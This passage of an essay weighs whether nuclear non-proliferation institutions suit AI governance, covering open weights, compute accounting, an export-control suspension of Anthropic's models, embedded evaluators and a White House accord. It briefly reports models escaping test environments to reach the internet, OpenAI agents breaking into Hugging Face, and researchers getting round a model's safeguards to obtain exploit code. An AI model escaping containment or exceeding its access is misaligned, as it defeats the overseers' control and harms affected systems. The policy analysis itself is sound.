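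People can copy the design of a nuclear weapon as easily as a model's weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Nuclear control survived such leaks because a design is useless without nuclear material. Running a stolen model also takes hardware, but far less than training it. Eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each can hold the one-terabyte file, while training takes thousands of chips, so a group that could never have trained the model may still be able to run it. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, therefore see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of weights, and a release could weaken controls that depend on hardware.

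### Production in a loop

Nuclear material mostly moves in one direction, from the mine to the reactor. Some countries recycle the plutonium in spent fuel into new fuel, but the material passes through a plant each time, where inspectors can measure it.

In AI production, later stages feed back into earlier ones in more places, usually inside one company. Developers have a model write answers to a set of problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the model on them. Once a model is in use, customers' conversations and ratings can become training data. Models now also write much of their developers' code, so a model used inside a company may help build its successor. A developer who finds a weakness during evaluation will often train the model again.

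Software makes it hard to say where one governance function ends and another begins. A developer might spend 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP running an existing model to write training material, then 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a new model on it. The training run alone is below the common threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, is above it. A compute accountant would have to decide whether running the older model was part of production or ordinary use. A deployment monitor would face the same question about the same chips and might answer it differently. An evaluator might test a version that the developer has already replaced.

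In Simon's terms, functions that were supposed to be separate are affecting each other quickly. But his theory is about rates, so it matters how often the developer changes the model. A developer that sells an unchanged model for six months gives evaluators something stable to test. If it replaces the model every few weeks, their findings soon go out of date unless the training team keeps the evaluators informed.

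A law could slow the loop at one point by requiring developers to freeze a version and submit it for testing before release. The frozen version would be the equivalent of a material balance area in nuclear safeguards. But a material balance area usually has physical boundaries, while a frozen version would exist only because the law required it. The law would also have to specify how much a developer may change the model before it needs another test.

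### One model for many purposes

The same model can serve a hospital, a bank and an army. Klyman and Piliero argue that no capability or "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a tool for writing business emails could also produce disinformation. They contrast this with civilian nuclear power, where the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries under which its partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

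Klyman and Piliero overstate a real contrast. They describe reprocessing as unique to bomb-making, although some civilian plants reprocess spent fuel for use in reactors. The nuclear thresholds were also partly negotiated, as Röhrlich argues, but they refer to something measurable. In a model, the same weights can produce both the drug and the poison, and the difference lies in what the user asks for and does with the answer. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* likewise attributes the harm to people misusing models that developers have already deployed.

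A single body for deployment monitoring would have to watch activities that already have their own regulators. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) takes this as a reason to improve existing institutions instead of creating new ones. Rules already cover almost every area where people might use AI, including product safety, bank loans and weapons testing. The essay also compares AI's possible contribution to weapons of mass destruction with that of more physics PhDs, whom no government regulates like weapons. The comparison isn't very convincing, because training a physicist takes years, while AI software can be copied quickly.

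Sector regulators can also miss problems that span sectors. If a hospital and a bank use the same model, a fault in it may affect both on the same day, but the health and banking regulators each see only their own part. The generality of AI models weakens the case for one monitor of all AI use but strengthens the case for testing the underlying model once, before its faults reach every sector.

### No equivalent of a detonation

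Even a single crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. The *AI Frontiers* essay describes the bomb's strategic value as binary, because a state either has one or does not. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose benefits depend on how good the technology is and how well people use it.

The IAEA's significant quantity and the test-ban organisation's sensors both depend on a sharp line of this kind. A model slightly better than last month's gives off no signal. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns against equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Doing so could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race.

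Small improvements in a model's skill can still have large effects, however. Suppose an attack on a computer network has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. That is about 3% when *p* is 70%, 35% when it is 90%, and 74% when it is 97%.

A regulator could set a limit on that curve, much as governments set one at 20% enrichment. Finding out where a model is on the curve would be harder, because *p* depends on the task, the tools available to the model and the skill of the tester.

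The lack of a detonation also makes it harder to get governments to act. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, republished in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval, argues that AI has had no moment like the bombings of 1945, when fear turned into political action. Several companies recently reported that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, which alarmed officials in Washington. According to the essay, these incidents are too remote from most people's lives to sustain pressure for lasting oversight.

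Stewart wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis went further that year and said there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk. These doubts are serious obstacles to a treaty. One bad accident could remove them, but software files would still be easy to copy.

### What is diffuse, and what is not

Grossi called the development of AI models "diffuse", as do Klyman and Piliero, who mean that it spans tens of firms and countries. They cite 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. That many developers would not overwhelm an inspectorate. Even if a different company had built each of the 51 models, the number of companies would be less than a fifth of the 276 facilities with weapons-usable material that the IAEA had to cover in 2000.

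Klyman and Piliero also observe that few actors have the computing power to build advanced models, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Part of their objection is about ownership, since private companies do most of the work and governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge. That raises a question of legal authority, which is separate from whether there are too many developers for inspectors to visit.

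AI use is clearly diffuse. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gained a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months. Published research methods are diffuse too, since nobody can take back a technique once other engineers have read about it. Open-weight models become diffuse as soon as they are released.

Before release, though, an open-weight model may be concentrated in as few hands as a closed one. Training a model near the frontier takes scarce chips whether or not the developer plans to release the weights, and at first only the developer has the file. A few hours after publication, there may be thousands of copies around the world. The model passes the second test, whether the object goes through few hands, only until its developer publishes it, and a later change of policy cannot bring the copies back.

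How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many freely available models were only one generation behind the leading ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months.

Suppose an international body restricts a closed model because it has a dangerous skill. If the four-month lag applies to that skill, a comparable model could be available to download about four months later, unless the restriction also covers developers of open models. A two-month evaluation would use up half of that time. The lag for a particular skill could be longer or shorter than the average, so a regulator could not safely plan around it.

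The *AI Frontiers* essay draws the harsher conclusion that states have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military tasks. No small group of companies would then control access to consequential uses. This is a strong argument against trying to contain AI by supervising only the leading developers.

The difficulty of containing AI is a weaker argument against supervising it for other reasons. New abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, so inspectors with access to a few companies could learn what many people will be able to do some months later. Governments could use that time to repair software or prepare hospitals, even if they could not stop the spread. But the nuclear system was built for containment, and most proposals to copy it also promise containment.

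### A template or a lesson?

The critics' case is strongest when it combines technical and political arguments. According to the *AI Frontiers* essay, the nuclear non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description. AI has no equivalent, because knowledge and trained models can be copied and chip supply may not stay concentrated. Export controls also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. At best, the controls delay the technology's spread, and a government can use that time to extend its lead or prepare.

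Afina and Lewis reach a similar verdict on inspections. They conclude that the IAEA's safeguards and verification methods would not work for AI, since it is intangible and increasingly open. They would look elsewhere for models:

- The US Food and Drug Administration could inspire a staged system for releasing AI products, with audits and risk assessments.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could be a model for an international body that supplies governments with evidence.
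- The International Telecommunication Union revises its radio rules at regular conferences, which might suit a technology that changes quickly.

Afina and Lewis reject the IAEA as a model, but the separate institutions they suggest still divide governance by function. Those functions depend less on counting objects than the IAEA's do.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also challenges the comparison by questioning how well nuclear governance worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand outside pressure, and they got it. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account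 of the essay, adds South Africa, which built six warheads and dismantled them as its domestic and foreign priorities changed.

Afina and Lewis rate the IAEA much more highly, crediting it with discovering several violations and, except in North Korea, helping significantly to reverse them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since inspectors can find a violation and a powerful government can then press the offender to stop. But a new AI agency that copied only the IAEA's inspections would lack that pressure, even if engineers found a perfect way to track model weights.

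Hatz offers the fullest reply to the critics. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for insights into AI governance, and found that many use the comparison for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike.

Some works borrow concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race, and found that investment in safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The newspaper columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. He thinks Chicken fits better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players can reach a stable arrangement over many rounds.

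Other researchers look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They expect rivals to react the same way to an AI treaty that preserves one country's lead. Hatz also considers it useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, so the critics' essays serve one of the purposes she describes.

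Her third purpose is to widen the range of options that people take seriously. If governments once discussed placing atomic energy under international ownership, a similar proposal for AI is at least thinkable. This is the least persuasive of the three, because governments ultimately rejected the idea.

Hatz's sample also favours her conclusion. She included only works that sought insights for AI in the nuclear field, and most people who do that presumably expect to find some. The 43 works show how researchers use the comparison but cannot show that it has led to better policy. Hatz notes that there is only one historical nuclear case, with no way to see how events would have gone otherwise.

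Better support for her view comes from the critics, who still learn from nuclear history while warning against copying it. Klyman and Piliero recommend that the United States and China share safety technology, as the Americans shared coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. This recommendation draws on nuclear history without proposing an agency. According to a study by Ding in Hatz's review, the two sides must trust each other more when the safety technology is more complex, because explaining it may expose sensitive information. A simple lock is therefore easier to share than a method for securing a frontier model.

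Besides objecting to the template, the *AI Frontiers* essay warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations of control, puts too much emphasis on weapons and takes time away from practical standards. Hatz answers that policymakers already use the comparison, so researchers should keep examining it. That is a good reason to correct policymakers' mistakes, but it is not a reason to start with nuclear examples. Aviation or medicine may be more useful examples for testing products or reporting accidents.

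The critics have shown that an agency could not count copies of a model as the IAEA counts plutonium, or recall a model once its weights were public, but they have not shown that the same limits apply to every part of AI production. Nuclear inspectors succeeded by tracking an ingredient that a weapons programme needed and could not copy. AI developers need chips and cannot copy them as they can copy weights. Baker, in another study that Hatz reviews, argues that if governments concentrate on hardware and develop verification methods in advance, the problems of verifying AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before.

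## Who answers to an international body when companies build the technology?

Private companies run many of the world's civilian reactors, and the IAEA inspects their fuel. Japan, rather than the company, signed the safeguards agreement that covers Kansai Electric, a utility listed on the Tokyo stock exchange. Under that agreement, Japan answers to the IAEA for all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The wording follows the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, which treats private utilities and state laboratories alike.

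The state runs a national accounting system and passes its duty on to operators through its own law, which requires them to measure their material, keep records and admit inspectors. The operator reports to the national authority, the authority reports to the IAEA, and the inspectors check both. If Kansai's books didn't balance, the IAEA would take the matter up with the Japanese government, which has the legal power to make the company explain, so the IAEA never has to take a utility to court. If the government gave no satisfactory answer, the agency's board could find that Japan had broken its agreement.

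Private ownership alone therefore does not rule out the nuclear model for AI. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, argues that since no company may own a nuclear weapon, states should control and own the most dangerous AI. He raises the idea of the European Union buying Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. But he also describes how civilian nuclear work proceeds under licences, inspections and safeguards, none of which requires the state to own the plant. AI lacks the link between companies and an international inspectorate, because no state has promised such a body that it will answer for the AI companies on its territory.

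Some specialists doubt that a state could keep such a promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting of more than 60 people from the nuclear and AI fields. Participants thought the US government has only a limited ability to influence the direction of AI research because private companies lead it. Four months later, however, the government forced two of the world's most capable models offline.

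### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had heavy safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive from the US government that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

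The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. This whole account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play the problem down.

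The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests. By the company's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

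The government stopped the company's product worldwide without owning a share in the company or needing a new statute, but the procedure had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that his office had not put the decision through an interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau had used a private letter to one company, which does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law allows this. Commerce put the licence requirement on the models themselves, and the bureau has previously held that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

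The letter also worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights. The company answered to only one government. Customers in other countries lost a service overnight, and US officials had no obligation to explain why to those customers' governments.

### Who can demand what

Governments test new models under agreements that companies enter voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI both examine models before release on this basis, and both governments took part in the thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. On 2 June 2026, the US president ordered agencies to build a voluntary framework under which developers could share a model up to 30 days before release. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power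 for the tests.

Under these agreements the institutes can request a model but cannot demand one. At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already restricted the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request, though it objected to making such a process the long-term default. American testing is thus voluntary, but backed by the threat that the government will limit a model's spread. The British institute has no similar way to stop a model that an American company runs from American servers.

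Companies have also invited outside evaluators in, with deeper access than pre-release testing gives. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. Its six members have desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data or privileged legal communications, and they normally cannot see the model's architecture, because evaluators may also work for competitors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the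 redactions excessive.

These terms are generous, but the company under examination offered them. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. Financial ties are another problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it.

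OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI presented it as meeting a different and weaker commitment, the White House accord. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI delivered less than Altman had pledged about two months earlier, and no outsider had the standing to enforce the pledge. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it evaluates models itself, but the OpenAI episode supports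 its concern about access.

Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control in the one-page document. Each company agrees to monitor its models in training and in use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, though Trump called it "morally binding".

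The accord has since gained deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but they give the government no right to read the auditor's report. The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, can legally compel testimony and documents, but its inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers.

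The European Union has gone furthest towards legally requiring companies to answer to an international body. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to companies, including American ones, that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, identified partly by a compute threshold. They must evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore demand answers from a developer without going through the developer's home government, which the IAEA cannot do with a nuclear utility.

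But the European Commission's power over a company depends on the company's wish to sell in Europe. A developer that did not want to comply could withhold a model from Europe and keep building it in California. Illinois law also places binding duties on developers, but the US Constitution forbids states to enter into treaties, so Illinois could not answer to an international body for the companies it regulates. The federal government would have to take on that role, and the administration has so far preferred promises to binding rules.

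### Certifying governments

One proposal would make companies answerable to an international body through their states, without sending international inspectors into laboratories. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. It would agree minimum standards with national regulators and check whether each state had written them into law and could enforce them. A certified state would license large data centres, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and each frontier model they develop. Small states without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf.

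States would enforce certification through trade. Participating states would refuse imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to export advanced chips there. Trager and colleagues take the idea from transport. The US aviation authority can bar a country's airlines if their home regulator falls short of international standards, and ports can turn away or detain ships from states that neglect maritime rules. States could also make enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments would need political will to avoid punishing a violator rather than to punish one.

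Trager and colleagues leave inspection of the companies to their own governments because inspectors may have to learn how a company made a frontier model to judge whether it is safe, and an international team could carry those methods home. This makes inspection less independent. The American government, for example, would be inspecting companies whose success it treats as a national interest. IAEA inspectors take their own samples at a plant, whereas the certifying organisation would mostly examine a regulator's performance. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA whom Trager and colleagues quote, once compared the agency's work to the regular inspection of a lift, saying that a notice that the owner of the house had inspected it would not be as credible.

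The small number of states with frontier developers is a bigger problem. If the organisation refused to certify a small country with one large data centre, other states would stop selling it chips, at little cost to themselves, and the country would probably change its law. If it refused to certify the United States, France would have to turn away American models, and Germany would have to turn away French cars that engineers had designed with an American model. The penalty would hurt nearly every participant, so few governments would impose it. Taiwanese and Dutch companies supply chips and chipmaking machines that American developers need, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage, but both depend on the United States for their security.

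Aviation avoids this problem because most countries have airlines, and any one of them can lose its landing rights without grounding everyone else. Trager and colleagues note that the departure of a few key markets could undo the stricter version of their scheme, and that the leading AI powers' interests diverge more than those of the nuclear powers, which all wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. They would give the most advanced AI states a greater say in the organisation, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear states. That might keep the United States and China inside, but it would also give them more influence over the body that certifies them.

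Certification would therefore work best on states that import AI or host data centres for others, and worst on the states where the most capable models are developed. The NPT has a similar imbalance, with lighter duties for the five recognised nuclear powers, but this was compatible with its main aim of stopping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with the same imbalance would exempt most of the laboratories it was meant to cover.

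Having only a few host countries does make part of the job easier, because an organisation with only two or three major regulators to examine could do so thoroughly. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier development. The scheme needs those two governments to join voluntarily, and trade pressure can then bring in the other countries.

### Decisions made by a few people

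Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, compares the heads of AI companies to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. But the president is elected, Congress can impeach him, and the military can refuse an unlawful order. Company heads answer to investors, and Gibbons sees few consequences for them when they stray from their stated missions or cause harm. Policy should therefore not rely on corporate goodwill, and rules should apply to every developer.

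The Fable case partly answers this complaint, since the government overruled a company head within three days of a release. But it did so through a private letter to one company, so a single department made the decision instead of a single executive, with little more procedure. Representative Gregory Meeks objected at the July hearing that such letters were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone. Official pressure does not always favour caution, either. Gibbons recounts that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted certain uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that the courts found this unlawful. Those rulings are a better example of the guardrails Gibbons wants than the export directive is. Anthropic itself has asked for a statutory process through which the government could block unsafe releases, and a state would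 need a similar process before it could credibly answer for its companies abroad.

In July 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, asked why Britain and the United States, the two governments that test models, should have assurance about safety when the other 191 UN members do not. His example was the partial release of Mythos 5 in June, which went to roughly a hundred American institutions although the technology affects people everywhere. He proposes creating a small UN evaluation unit from technical services the UN already has, and inviting the laboratories to extend to it the agreements they have with the British and American governments.

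The unit would be cheap and could begin work without a treaty. For a government with no testing institute of its own, even a modest report from a body it helps to fund would be better than a company's press release. But the unit would have the same main defect as the agreements it copied, because a laboratory could refuse it access or withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. Washington might also object to a UN team handling a model that the US government had recently kept from all foreigners.

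Accascina finds encouragement in the IAEA's early years. In 1953 an agreement between Washington and Moscow also looked impossible, but the agency existed four years later. It gained a general mandate to inspect only with the NPT, more than a decade after that. A UN evaluation unit might also be created first and gain its powers later, but if it followed the IAEA's path, the wait could be long and the powers would come from a separate agreement among states.

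### Drawing the line around companies

If states have to answer for companies, international bodies could also organise their oversight by company instead of by function. A company has an address and directors, so a government can contact it directly. A supervisor responsible for the whole company would not need to decide where compute accounting ends and model evaluation or deployment monitoring begins. Bank examiners and METR's team at Anthropic have roughly this role.

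Over several years, boundaries drawn around companies would probably shift more than boundaries drawn around functions. The accord commits six companies, and a seventh could train a comparable model without signing anything. Companies also split, merge and sell data centres, and they depend on one another. Anthropic offers Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a supervisor with access only to OpenAI would have missed the evidence on Hugging Face's damaged systems.

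Nuclear safeguards still apply when a reactor changes owners because the state's duty is tied to the material. If Kansai sold a reactor, Japan would still have to account for the plutonium in it. A similar promise for AI would cover any company on a state's territory, including a newcomer, from the day it trained a model above an agreed size. The company would be answerable, but the duty would depend on something an inspector can find and measure, most obviously chips and the computation they perform.

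## Can computing power be accounted for like nuclear material?

AI chips resemble nuclear material more closely than any other part of AI production does. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and training an advanced model takes many thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for building oversight on these facts. It compares computing power with the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) on four properties that matter to a regulator: outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, owners can keep others from using them, engineers can measure their capacity, and few companies make the chips. It rates computing power high on all four and none of the other inputs high on any.

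Its evidence for the small number of companies is strong, though a few years old. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual AI chips. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, but a register could start tracking chips at the factory, whoever designed them.

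### Chips as centrifuges

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Enrichment turns yellowcake into uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and training uses chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, so an outsider has time to notice them and places to look.

A footnote in the appendix makes the comparison more exact by matching chips to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and data to the material that passes through them. On this reading, a chip register would count only the machines. The IAEA counts centrifuges too, but it also measures the uranium that enters and leaves the plant, and it can check one figure against the other. AI inspectors couldn't do this even with a perfect chip register, because the product of a data centre is a file that people can copy without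 anything going missing from the original.

The paper also concedes that chips give off no radiation, so customs officers can't find them at a port with the detectors they use for uranium.

Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* went further in 2025, arguing that chip supply is much easier to monitor than nuclear supply because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, while there are nine nuclear powers and may soon be ten. This compares chip suppliers with countries that have nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Belfield's count of manufacturers is a fairer comparison and supports the same conclusion. The three judgements are not independent, since Brundage and Belfield both co-authored the paper by Sastry and colleagues.

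The *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear comparison takes the opposite view. According to Digi24, it argues that inspectors can track nuclear materials far better than the components of an AI system. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the essay counts models among the components, while Brundage was writing about chips. He also limits his claim, saying an agency could probably keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, which cost billions of dollars each, but he expects the top 100 to be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still.

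### Counting chips and counting computation

Accounting for chips means tracking a stock, while accounting for computation means tracking a flow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the corresponding units: FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware can work, and FLOP measures the work done in a training run. An inspector who counts chips on Tuesday and again on Friday should get the same number. By then the computation done in between is over, and the chips look the same whether they spent those days training a model, answering customers or forecasting the weather.

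Consider a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of their top speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 29 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

The chip count sets a limit on what the owner could have done. With only 1,000 of these chips, the same run would take almost eight years, so an inspector who was sure of that number could rule the run out. For the owner of 100,000 chips, the count shows only that the run was possible.

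The 29 days are also a kind of breakout time, the nuclear field's term for how long a state would need to build a bomb from its present position. Brundage recalls that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for about a year. For AI, he speculates that some decisive changes might take only hours or even seconds. Training a model from scratch takes longer, but an inspector who visited the data centre monthly could still arrive after the run had finished.

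To account for computation, inspectors would compare what the chips could have done with what the operator declared, much as the IAEA balances a plant's books. In 30 days at full speed, the hypothetical data centre could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator declares work that comes to 40% of this and explains the other 60% as waiting time. If the chips actually ran at 45%, the undeclared work would come to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, so an error of five percentage points could hide an entire regulated training run.

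Large reprocessing plants have a similar problem, but inspectors there can measure the plutonium again. After a computation has finished, inspectors can check only the records, which the operator keeps.

### A fixed limit and a falling requirement

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global system that could halt large training runs, and they choose compute as the trigger partly because tests for dangerous abilities may miss dangers nobody anticipated. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

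Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and better methods reduce this by a factor of three every year. After two years it would take 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the yearly factor were six, it would take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows what this would mean for the same chips.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
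|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 days | 11 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 19 hours | 80 days |

With a threefold annual gain, the model would fall below the European threshold after about two years and one month, and with a sixfold annual gain, after 15 months. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium was 8 kg in 2001, and that figure is still usable today. A clever designer may need less plutonium, but nobody expects the requirement to fall to one thirty-sixth in two years.

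The last column concerns the chip register. A thief who took 1% of the chips in the hypothetical data centre would have 1,000. Without efficiency gains, the run would take almost eight years on those chips, so the theft would hardly matter. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the thief could finish in under three months. An error that inspectors could safely ignore when they set up the register might be unacceptable soon afterwards, and faster chips would shorten the time further.

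A regulator can move the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on which models the regulator wants to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for two years, a regulator would have to raise a limit of 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ to cover only the leading models. To keep covering everything as capable as today's models, it would have to lower the original limit to 1.1 × 10²⁵, even with the slower efficiency gain. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. This would spare companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would also exempt models with abilities that worried legislators when they wrote the law.

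The European Commission can change the compute limit through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide on the new limit. The regulator would adjust it whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. That is sensible, but the people who count computation would need regular results from the people who test models.

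### What a training total leaves out

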